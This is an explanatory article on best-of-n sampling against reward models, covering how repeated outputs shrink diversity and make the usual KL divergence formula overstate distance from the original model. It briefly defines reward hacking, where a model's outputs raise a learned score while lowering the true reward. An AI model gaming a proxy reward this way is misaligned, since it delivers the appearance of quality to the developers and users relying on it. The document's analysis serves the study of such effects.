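# How duplicate and low-diversity outputs limit selection against a reward model

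## Choosing the best of several sampled answers

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A system samples n responses to the same prompt, scores each with a separate reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The method depends on the samples being different. If ten of sixteen samples are copies of one response, the system is choosing among at most seven different responses. Language models often repeat themselves, word for word or in substance, especially after the last stages of their training. This raises the questions of what selection can achieve when outputs repeat, and how to measure the optimization applied when "best of 16" may mean a choice among sixteen different responses or among two.

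### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model assigns "It's" a probability of 0.3, then "Paris" 0.9, then the end of the response 0.8. The response "It's Paris" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216, so it should turn up about 216 times in a thousand sampled responses.

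Every possible response gets a probability in this way, so for many purposes one can treat the model as a probability distribution over complete responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n, does this. The distribution for a given prompt and decoding settings is usually called the policy. The definition includes the settings because they change the probabilities. Temperature, for example, divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, and a higher value spreads probability over more tokens.

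If each token in a 300-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Exact repeats of long responses can therefore be very rare, even when the responses all have essentially the same meaning.

### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a score, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

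P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3.2 can't be interpreted by itself. Some other reward models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

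In both cases the score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses separate notation for the learned score and the true reward, and applies the term "reward hacking" only to behaviour that raises the learned score while lowering the true reward. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response, which may not be the best one.

### How best-of-n works

The procedure has three steps:

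1. Draw n responses independently from the policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Choosing the best of n sampled answers changes no weights, but it defines a new distribution over responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses this distribution as a policy. When n = 1, it is the original policy, which the paper calls the reference policy. As n grows, the expected reward rises and the new policy moves further from the reference. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a practical trade-off between reward and compute, since each extra sample requires another generation.

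If a reward model scores deterministically, identical responses get the same score, so a duplicate can't raise the highest score in the sample. Generating the duplicate still takes as much compute as generating a new response would have.

In rejection sampling, developers use the same generate-and-score procedure to make training data. They sample several completions for each prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them. According to Lambert, successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and some remove duplicates.

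Selection can keep the best completion for each prompt or the best completions overall. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four completions each. Keeping the best completion per prompt selects scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five overall selects two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Selecting overall is more exposed to duplicates, because if one completion is selected, so are all its copies. It also compares scores across prompts, which is unreliable for a reward model trained only on pairs that share a prompt.

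### Tuning on preferences and on checkable answers

Developers often apply best-of-n to a model that they have already trained to give higher-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on preference data, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty limits how far this adjustment moves the model from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this last step.

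Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses relative to a reference model. The term "preference tuning" covers both methods.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check of the answer. In Lambert's example, the task is to sum all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77, and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is typically a set of unit tests.

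*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which preference tuning narrowed the range of a model's outputs, though one of them found no meaningful change for instruction following.

### Measuring spread and distance

One small example illustrates four quantities that recur in work on this subject. In it, a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. Before tuning, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.25. After tuning, it gives A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

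**Entropy** measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over the outputs, weighted by their probabilities p, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The four equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and tuning lowers it to 0.94 nats. A model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero.

**KL divergence** measures how far one policy has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the log ratio of new to old probability:

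KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or about 0.45 nats. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. A model that switched to four new, equally likely answers would be just as varied as before, yet its divergence would be much larger, so KL divergence does not directly measure narrowness. For best-of-n, researchers commonly calculate the divergence from a formula that contains only n, but Beirami and colleagues show that this formula can greatly overestimate it when outputs repeat.

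**Collision probability** is the chance that two independent samples are identical, and it equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs. It is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 before tuning and 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 afterwards. Sixteen samples form 120 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs rises from about 30 to about 62. The negative logarithm of the collision probability is called the Rényi entropy of order 2, which appears in the mathematics of best-of-n.

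The **effective number of outputs** is one divided by the collision probability. It is the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues note that it equals K when there are K equally likely outputs. Here it falls from 4 to 1.92. Ecologists use the same quantity to count species.

The effective number of 1.92 describes how much answers typically repeat, not how many different answers the reward model will score. Squaring the probabilities gives rare answers almost no weight in the sum, but best-of-n can still find them. An answer with probability 0.1 appears at least once in sixteen draws 81% of the time, and if it is the best answer, one appearance is enough.

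A low effective number of choices isn't always a fault, because a question with one right answer should get one answer. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare a model's collision probability with that of a target population, such as human survey respondents, and call it mode collapse when the model's is higher. If it is twice as high, the model has half as many effective choices as the target. More loosely, mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few outputs even though other acceptable ones exist.

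In practice nobody can list every possible response, so researchers estimate the collision probability from samples. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) uses the fraction of sample pairs that match, which is an unbiased estimate. If three of four samples agree, three of the six pairs match, so the estimate is 1/2 and the effective number is its inverse, 2. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625, which is too high because it also pairs each sample with itself. When no pair matches, the estimate is 0 and its inverse is undefined, so the paper records the number of samples by convention. With only a handful of samples, researchers can't distinguish an effective number of a thousand from one of a million.

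### Strings, answers and meanings

All of these measures depend directly on what counts as "the same" output, except KL divergence when it is computed over strings rather than answers. Two outputs can be the same at three common levels.

At the level of the string, two samples match only if every token is identical. Such samples are exact duplicates.

To compare responses by their final answers, a program extracts the answer from each response and ignores the rest. *Sample What You Say* (2026) formalizes this with a parser that maps each response to an outcome. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that map to it.

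Samples that differ in wording but agree in answer or content are semantic duplicates. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers when each implies the other, then compute the entropy over the groups. They put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" in one group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also describes a version that uses only the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

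*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) draws sixteen samples per prompt. If a model were sampled that many times on the earlier problem of summing the primes below 20, all sixteen responses could wrongly count 1 as a prime. Ten might add the numbers in order, while the other six might make pairs that sum to 20 (1 + 19, 3 + 17, 7 + 13) and then add 2, 5 and 11. No two responses would have exactly the same wording, but all of them would give 78 as the answer.

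| Level | Two samples match if | Matching pairs out of 120 | Estimated effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | every token is identical | 0 | undefined (16 by convention) |
| Meaning | they use the same argument | 60 | 2 |
| Final answer | they end in the same number | 120 | 1 |

A reward model could pick the clearest of these sixteen responses, but it could not pick a correct one because none of them is correct. The level at which responses need to differ therefore depends on the purpose of the selection. For a mathematics problem, it is mostly the final answer that matters, while two short stories with the same plot may still differ in ways that a reader cares about.

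Grouping strings more coarsely can only raise the collision probability. Two strings with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 contribute 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 to the collision probability when they count as different, and 0.3² = 0.09 when they count as the same. Published diversity figures are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same grouping.

Grouping by meaning also takes judgement. Farquhar and colleagues report that, for a question about when a television service launched, their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter in that context. Skobelev and colleagues allow for graded similarity instead, in which each pair of responses gets a score between 0 and 1 and the collision probability becomes the average score.

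### Average quality, selected quality and gain

Best-of-n results involve three quantities that are easy to mix up: the average quality of a single sample, the quality of the selected response, and the difference between them, called the selection gain.

In Lambert's table of scores, the first prompt has a slightly lower average than the fifth but a higher best score, and its scores vary more. Its completions score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.425, so selecting the best one gains 0.275 over the average. The fifth prompt's completions score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.45, so selecting the best one gains 0.15.

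Those gains are in reward-model score, however, which almost always rises when the highest-scoring response is selected. Checking whether the responses improved requires a separate measure. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, measure the gain in correctness as the accuracy of the selected answers minus the average accuracy of the samples the reward model chose from. When there is no answer key, other reward models can act as judges. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses them to compare the response selected from eight candidates per prompt with a random pick from the same eight.

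Which of two models gains more from selection can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose best-of-16 raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and another's from 80% to 90%. The first model gains twice as many percentage points. But Zhang and Li also consider the share of remaining errors that selection removes, which is a third for the first model and half for the second. Someone choosing which model to deploy with best-of-16 would compare the final accuracies, 60% and 90%. The gain matters when deciding whether the fifteen extra samples are worth the compute.

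## How repeated outputs change the measured distance from the original model

Researchers want to know how far best-of-n moves a policy because one that stays close to the original model probably keeps most of its abilities, while one that has moved far has had more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The usual formula for the KL divergence is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.835 nats regardless of the model, prompt or reward model. It is accurate when every response is so improbable that samples almost never repeat.

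### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model has a finite number of possible outputs for a prompt, and no two get the same score. Beirami and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per output, ordered from worst to best, with each segment as long as the output's probability. Sampling a response is then the same as drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the output whose segment contains it. A larger number never gives a worse output, so the best of n samples is the output whose segment contains the largest of n random numbers.

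All n numbers fall below a point t with probability tⁿ. If an output's segment runs from a to b, best-of-n therefore returns it with probability

bⁿ − aⁿ

If a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, ranked from worst to best, their cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Choosing the best of n = 4 samples lowers the worst output's probability to 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, raises the middle one's slightly to 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648, and raises the best one's to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones is about 0.445 nats.

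The formula assumes that every segment is extremely short. The ratio of new to old probability for an output at point t is then almost exactly the slope of tⁿ, which is n × tⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln t. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For those outputs, t is distributed like the largest of n uniform random numbers, so the average of ln t is −1/n. Substituting this average gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

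OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a distance of ln n nats from the original model. The exact distance is nearly 1 nat lower when n is large.

The short-segment step ignores repetition because it treats every point on the line as a different output, so a number landing at 0.95 beats one landing at 0.94. In the three-output example, both points belong to the same output, and selection can't prefer one copy to another. The formula therefore gives 0.636 nats instead of the correct 0.445. OpenAI's post attaches the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has a positive probability. No language model strictly meets this condition, since each response it can produce has some positive probability, but in practice the size of those probabilities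 is what matters.

### Why it is an upper bound

Many papers used the formula as an equality before Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound on the true divergence. Each output contributes one term to the true KL, calculated from its total probability before and after selection. The formula replaces that term with an integral over the output's segment, as if the segment held many outputs of slightly different quality, and this integral is always at least as large as the term. The difference equals the output's best-of-n probability multiplied by the KL divergence between the winning number's distribution within the segment and a uniform distribution over it. The winning number is more likely to fall near the right-hand end of the segment, and the formula counts this as a change in the policy even though every point in the segment produces the same text.

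Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The KL divergence between the distribution of the largest of n independent exponential draws and that of a single draw is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. An order-preserving function turns those draws into rewards, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. If the function maps many different draws to the same reward, it discards information and the divergence usually shrinks. The divergence equals the bound when rewards are continuous, without gaps, and each reward corresponds to a single response.

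Mroueh's proof also allows different responses to share a score, which the first proof excludes. This matters for rewards that only mark an answer correct or incorrect. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n reweights responses by score alone, so all the correct responses keep their probabilities relative to one another. The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model therefore equals the divergence between their score distributions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same equality for policies that reweight responses exponentially by reward. With a pass-or-fail check, the formula can therefore be far too high even if no two responses are worded the same.

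The simplest case has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n samples are copies of it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns the better output. That policy's KL from the original model is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because it doubles the better output's probability from 0.5 to 1. The true KL therefore never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit. The table also gives the true KL for ten equally likely outputs, calculated from bⁿ − aⁿ.

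| n | Formula | True KL, two outputs | True KL, ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.629 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 1.733 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 2.293 |

With ten equally likely outputs, the formula is nearly right at n = 4 but about 0.9 nats too high at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues plotted the same comparison for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 such outputs. In each case, the true KL levelled off when n was roughly equal to the number of outputs.

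### How large the error can be

The formula's error for a given prompt is at most

2n(n − 1) × exp(−H₂)

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, so exp(−H₂) is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are identical. Since n samples form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. For n = 16, it guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if the effective number of outputs, exp(H₂), is at least 48,000.

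A small value of this bound guarantees a small error, but a large value doesn't show that the error is large. For ten equally likely outputs and n = 4, the bound is 2.4 nats and the actual error is 0.007 nats. One reason is that the bound doesn't depend on the reward, while the actual error depends heavily on whether the repeated outputs are the ones selected. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.5 and the other half of the probability is spread over responses that never repeat. If the common response is the worst, best-of-16 almost never returns it, and bⁿ − aⁿ gives an error of about 0.00003 nats. If it is the best, the error is 1.142 nats. In both cases the collision probability is the same, and about half of the samples are copies of one response.

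Beirami and colleagues also prove that, for large n, the error is at least ln(nε), up to terms that grow more slowly than ln n, where ε is the original model's probability of producing the best output. The n samples contain nε copies of that output on average. The true KL can't exceed ln(1/ε), but the formula keeps rising with ln n, so the error grows without limit. When the best output is likely to appear many times, the error is close to ln(nε) − 1.

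The pattern is different when the best output is rare. One of the paper's constructed cases has five outputs, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, selection usually returns the second-best output and rarely the best, so the true KL is about 1.41 nats, against 3.62 from the formula. The true KL stays near that level until n approaches 10,000, when the best output starts to turn up more often, and then climbs towards ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. So even if the KL levels off at moderate n, further sampling may still change the policy.

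### Estimating the divergence when outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the original model's probability of the response that best-of-n actually returned. Calling that probability ε, the estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The second part of the expression treats the returned response as the best possible output and accounts for its repeats correctly, while the first part treats all lower-ranked outputs as if they never repeated. The expression never exceeds the usual formula and reduces to it when ε is tiny. For two equally likely outputs at n = 4, the expression gives 0.499 nats and the usual formula gives 0.636, compared with a true value of 0.459. At n = 16, the expression matches the true value to three decimals.

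If ε were the probability of the best output the model can produce, the expression would be a proven upper bound. That output is usually unknown, so the estimator uses the returned response's probability instead. The estimator's average is conjectured to still be at least as large as the true KL. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. The average of a simpler expression, ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε), is a proven upper bound, but it is too high by nearly 1 nat when n is large and repeats are rare. Single estimates can also vary a lot between runs if a rare, high-scoring response appears among the samples in only some of them.

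The authors tested the estimator on Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1. They picked four prompts by hand: turn a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, name the capital of France, and give three tips for staying healthy. They used two rewards, the response's log probability under the model and its brevity. With the log-probability reward, the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20 on the two prompts with the least varied responses, including the one about France. The new estimator stayed close to the tighter upper bound, which the authors calculated by bounding the best response's probability from 100 samples. They saw similar trends with the brevity reward.

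These tests show that the error occurs with a real model, but not how common it is. The prompts were hand-picked, and the log-probability reward scores the most probable response highest, which favors duplicated responses. A reward model that gave unusual answers higher scores would produce a smaller error on the same prompts.

In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) give a newer method for estimating KL that needs no response probabilities. They study soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n samples at random, with weights proportional to e^(β × reward). As β increases, the method favours high scores more strongly and approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their estimate is ln n minus the entropy of the weights, averaged over many sets of samples. They prove that this average is an upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n and exceeds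 the KL reached with unlimited samples by at most ln 2.

Copies share the weight equally in this calculation, so repetition raises the entropy and lowers the estimate. If β is very large and there are two equally likely outputs, the average estimate is 0.728 nats for n = 16, close to the true value of 0.693. At n = 4 it is 0.678, which is less accurate than the ordinary formula. An earlier bound, from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards, so repetition doesn't change it.

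Phan and colleagues checked their estimate on a model with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the KL exactly. They kept the model fixed and moved the high rewards from its most likely outputs to its rarest ones. The true KL was much larger when the rare outputs had the high rewards, and the estimate followed it closely. The bound from Aminian and colleagues was the same in every case.

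### Reward curves drawn with the formula

Papers on reward models often plot reward against KL divergence to show how much a method improves the reward for a given distance from the original model. In the best-known example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized models against a learned "proxy" reward model and judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human preferences. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL from the formula, first up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

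The rewards in such a plot come from actual samples, so repetition doesn't distort them. But the formula places each best-of-n point too far to the right, so best-of-n seems to need more divergence than it really does to reach a given reward. In the two-output example, best-of-16 almost always returns the better output, and its true divergence is 0.693 nats. If reinforcement learning produced a model that behaved identically, measuring its divergence directly would also give 0.693 nats. A plot that used the formula for best-of-n would show the two identical policies at different distances, with best-of-n at 1.835 nats and the reinforcement learning model at 0.693.

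Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves conservative. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, and correcting for duplicates could only widen that difference. The correction also moves the whole best-of-n curve to the left, so the gold reward starts to fall at a smaller divergence than the plot shows. A KL limit read from the plotted peak would be too high for a policy whose KL was measured directly.

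It is hard to say how much this affects the published results. At n = 60,000 there are about 1.8 billion pairs of samples, and the general bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if the effective number of outputs is above roughly 700 billion. Prompts with long answers may well meet that condition, but those with short answers often won't. At the same n, the error can also be small for one prompt and large for another, which an average over prompts would hide.

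Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use the formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and call it the conventional measure of optimization pressure. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct at a temperature of 1, and the formula gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats at the largest n. They left pairs of identical responses out of their reward models' training data. Their main result wouldn't change if the formula were wrong, because it relates the amount of preference data to the highest gold reward over all values of n, regardless of the KL divergence at which that reward occurs.

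### Different wording, same meaning

Exact repetition is rarely a problem for long responses. If no response has a probability above 2 in 100 trillion, as in the earlier 300-token example, the formula's error at n = 16 is at most about a hundred-billionth of a nat. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, defend the formula by arguing that there are so many possible responses, each with such a low probability, that the true KL is almost equal to the bound. This holds for the divergence between distributions over strings, provided that scores rarely tie.

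It leaves open how much the content of the responses has changed. If each string has one meaning, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the total exactly:

KL over strings = KL over meanings + average KL over wordings within a meaning

The last term averages over meanings, weighted by their probabilities under the new policy. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) applies this identity to agents whose text is decoded into actions, where many different strings can produce the same action. If the reward depends only on the action, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the original model's distribution over wordings for each action, so the last term is zero. When a reward model scores text, the score usually depends on wording too, so some of the divergence from best-of-n comes from changes in phrasing.

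A constructed example, derived from the formulas above and not a published finding, shows how large that part can be. A prompt has two equally likely meanings, each with thousands of equally likely paraphrases. The reward model always prefers the first meaning to the second, and it prefers some phrasings to others among responses with the same meaning. Samples almost never repeat word for word, so the string-level KL of best-of-16 matches the formula's value of 1.835 nats. At the level of meaning there are only two outputs, and the KL is 0.693 nats. The other 1.142 nats, or 62% of the total, come from selecting among paraphrases with the same meaning. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises the string-level KL to 3.175 nats but leaves the meaning-level KL at 0.693.

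The string-level and meaning-level KL depend on how the reward model ranks responses. If it ranked them only by meaning and broke ties at random, both would be 0.693 nats. If it ranked them only by phrasing, and phrasing were independent of meaning, the string-level KL would be 1.835 nats and the meaning-level KL would be zero. A figure computed from n alone would be the same in both cases.

Which level to report depends on the question. The string-level figure covers all the selection that the reward model has applied, including selection caused by quirks such as higher scores for certain openings or formats, so it is relevant to reward hacking. Divergence in wording can also be useful, if some phrasings are clearer than others. The meaning-level figure is the one needed to tell whether the system now gives different answers. Estimating it requires grouping the samples by meaning and comparing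 how often each group occurs before and after selection. As with the diversity measures, the result depends on the grouping, and a coarser grouping can lower the figure but not raise it.

Some systems select during generation instead of at the end. In blockwise best-of-n, the system generates n candidates for the next block of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL is at most the ordinary formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For a 300-token response in blocks of 30 tokens, with n = 4, the bound is 10 × 0.636, or about 6.4 nats. A short block is much more likely to repeat than a whole response, so this bound can be loose even when no two complete responses match.

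### Selection on top of tuning

When best-of-n runs on a tuned model, it is tempting to find the distance from the model before tuning by adding two numbers: the KL of the tuned model and the formula for best-of-n. The exact relation is slightly different:

KL(selected ‖ original) = KL(selected ‖ tuned) + average of ln(p_tuned / p_original) over selected outputs

The first term measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the tuned model. The second measures the effect of tuning by averaging the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original model's over the outputs that selection returns. The tuned model's own KL averages the same log ratio over its typical outputs, which may be quite different from the selected ones. If the tuned model also samples at a different temperature from the original, the second term should include that change.

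Suppose a task has only two outputs, success and failure, and the reward ranks success higher. Tuning raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.881, and best-of-4 then raises it to 0.9998. The calculation below is also a derivation rather than a published finding.

| | Simple addition | Exact split |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.636 | 0.125 |
| Tuning | 0.328 | 0.566 |
| Total | 0.964 | 0.691 |

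Simple addition overstates the divergence due to selection by 0.511 nats, because four samples from the tuned model are mostly copies of the same success. It also understates the divergence due to tuning by 0.238 nats, because it averages the log ratio over all the tuned model's outputs, including failures. Tuning made failures less likely, so their log ratio is negative, and selection removes nearly all of them. The total is 0.273 nats too high and exceeds ln 2, the maximum divergence any policy can have from a model with two equally likely outputs.

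When outputs don't repeat, the sum can be too low instead. Suppose that tuning makes a model exactly reproduce best-of-4 sampling from the original model, which is the kind of target that Gui and colleagues train towards. If outputs never repeat and both stages use the same reward, the tuned model has a KL of 0.636 nats from the original. Each of its responses is equivalent to the best of four original ones, so applying best-of-4 to it gives best-of-16 from the original model. That has a KL of 1.835 nats, but adding the two stages gives only 1.273. The sum can therefore overstate or understate the distance, depending on how much the tuned model repeats itself and whether selection favours the outputs that tuning had already made more likely.

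### Sampling until a score is high enough

Another selection method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, avoids the problem. It draws samples until a response reaches a chosen reward threshold and returns that response, rather than drawing a fixed number. If a single sample passes with probability w, every passing response becomes 1/w times as likely and every other response becomes impossible. The KL divergence is therefore exactly ln(1/w), however often individual responses repeat.

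The value of w is usually unknown, but the number of draws provides an unbiased estimate of the KL. If the first passing response comes on draw M, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

or zero if the first draw passes. The sum includes the term 1/j only when the first j draws all fail, which has a probability of (1 − w)^j. The average estimate is therefore the sum of (1 − w)^j / j over all j, and that series equals ln(1/w). Nothing in the argument requires different draws to give different text. It doesn't use the model's token probabilities either, so it works for a model that returns only text.

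An estimate from a single run is rough. When half of all samples pass, the true KL is 0.693 nats, but half of the runs give an estimate of zero, and a run that needs five draws gives 2.083 nats. Averaging over many runs or prompts removes most of this noise.

Threshold sampling takes 1/w draws on average, so a threshold that only one response in a thousand reaches takes about a thousand draws, and a threshold that no response reaches makes the process run forever. In Beirami and colleagues' examples, best-of-n beat the original model's responses more often than threshold sampling did at the same KL. However, they found that threshold sampling raised the reward more for a given amount of compute.

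## How much selection can gain from a narrow set of outputs

If a reward model always ranks responses correctly, best-of-n returns the best response among the samples, so it is limited only by what the samples contain. Real reward models make mistakes, so a narrow set of outputs leaves less to gain but also gives the reward model fewer chances to make serious mistakes.

### What the samples are likely to contain

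If one sample is correct with probability p, all n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is correct, known as coverage or pass@n, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples of coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct. Coverage is 97% with ten samples when each has a 30% chance of being correct, and 99.5% with fifty samples when each has a 10% chance. If the reward model always ranks correct responses first, the accuracy of the selected response equals coverage.

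This formula still holds when outputs repeat, because p is the total probability of all correct responses, including duplicates. But p is defined for a single prompt, and averaging over prompts can hide a lack of variety. Suppose two models are each right half of the time. The first has p = 0.5 on every prompt, so sixteen samples almost always include a correct answer. The second always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that answer is right for half of the prompts, so its coverage is 50% at every n. Putting the average accuracy of 0.5 into the formula would give 99.998% coverage at n = 16 for both models.

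The same reasoning gives the expected number of distinct outputs. An output with probability pᵢ appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and adding these probabilities over all outputs gives

expected distinct outputs = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

With ten equally likely outputs, sixteen draws produce an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶) ≈ 8.1 distinct ones, so nearly half of the generation compute goes to duplicates. Seeing all ten takes about 29 draws on average.

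The expected number of distinct answers can fall much less than the effective number of outputs. In the earlier example, tuning moved four equally likely answers to probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number fell from 4 to 1.92. The expected number of distinct answers in sixteen draws falls only from 3.96 to 3.44. In four draws it falls from 2.73 to 2.02, so the loss of variety matters more with fewer draws.

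### The best of ten outputs

To calculate the gain from selection, suppose that each of the ten equally likely outputs has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution, with new rewards for every prompt. The best of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. More sampling cannot raise the average gain above that, because the model produces only these ten outputs. The table compares this model with one whose outputs never repeat.

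| n | Distinct outputs out of ten | Selected reward, ten outputs | Selected reward, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1.43 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 10.0 | 1.54 | 2.34 |

The number of distinct outputs sets the ceiling, but their probabilities determine how quickly sampling approaches it. If one output has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the ceiling is still 1.54. Sixteen draws then produce only 2.3 distinct outputs on average, and it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular rare one. Someone who stopped at sixteen might conclude that more draws wouldn't help, even though they hadn't yet achieved most of the possible gain.

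### Win rates when outputs tie

Researchers often report a win rate instead of an average reward. Beirami and colleagues define it as the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh sample from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win. If scores never tie, each of the n + 1 responses involved is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1). This gives an upper bound:

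win rate ≤ n/(n + 1)

For n = 16 the bound is 94.1%. Copies create ties, so a model that repeats itself falls short of it. Beirami and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most

(n − 1)/2 × exp(−H₂)

where exp(−H₂) is again the collision probability. At n = 16, an effective number of outputs of 750 guarantees a shortfall of no more than one percentage point. The KL formula needed an effective number of 48,000 for its own guarantee of 0.01 nats, so win rates tolerate much more repetition.

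Like the KL guarantee, this guarantee can be very loose. For ten equally likely outputs and n = 16, it allows a shortfall of 0.75, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 0.5. The actual win rate is 92.8%, only 1.3 points below the upper bound.

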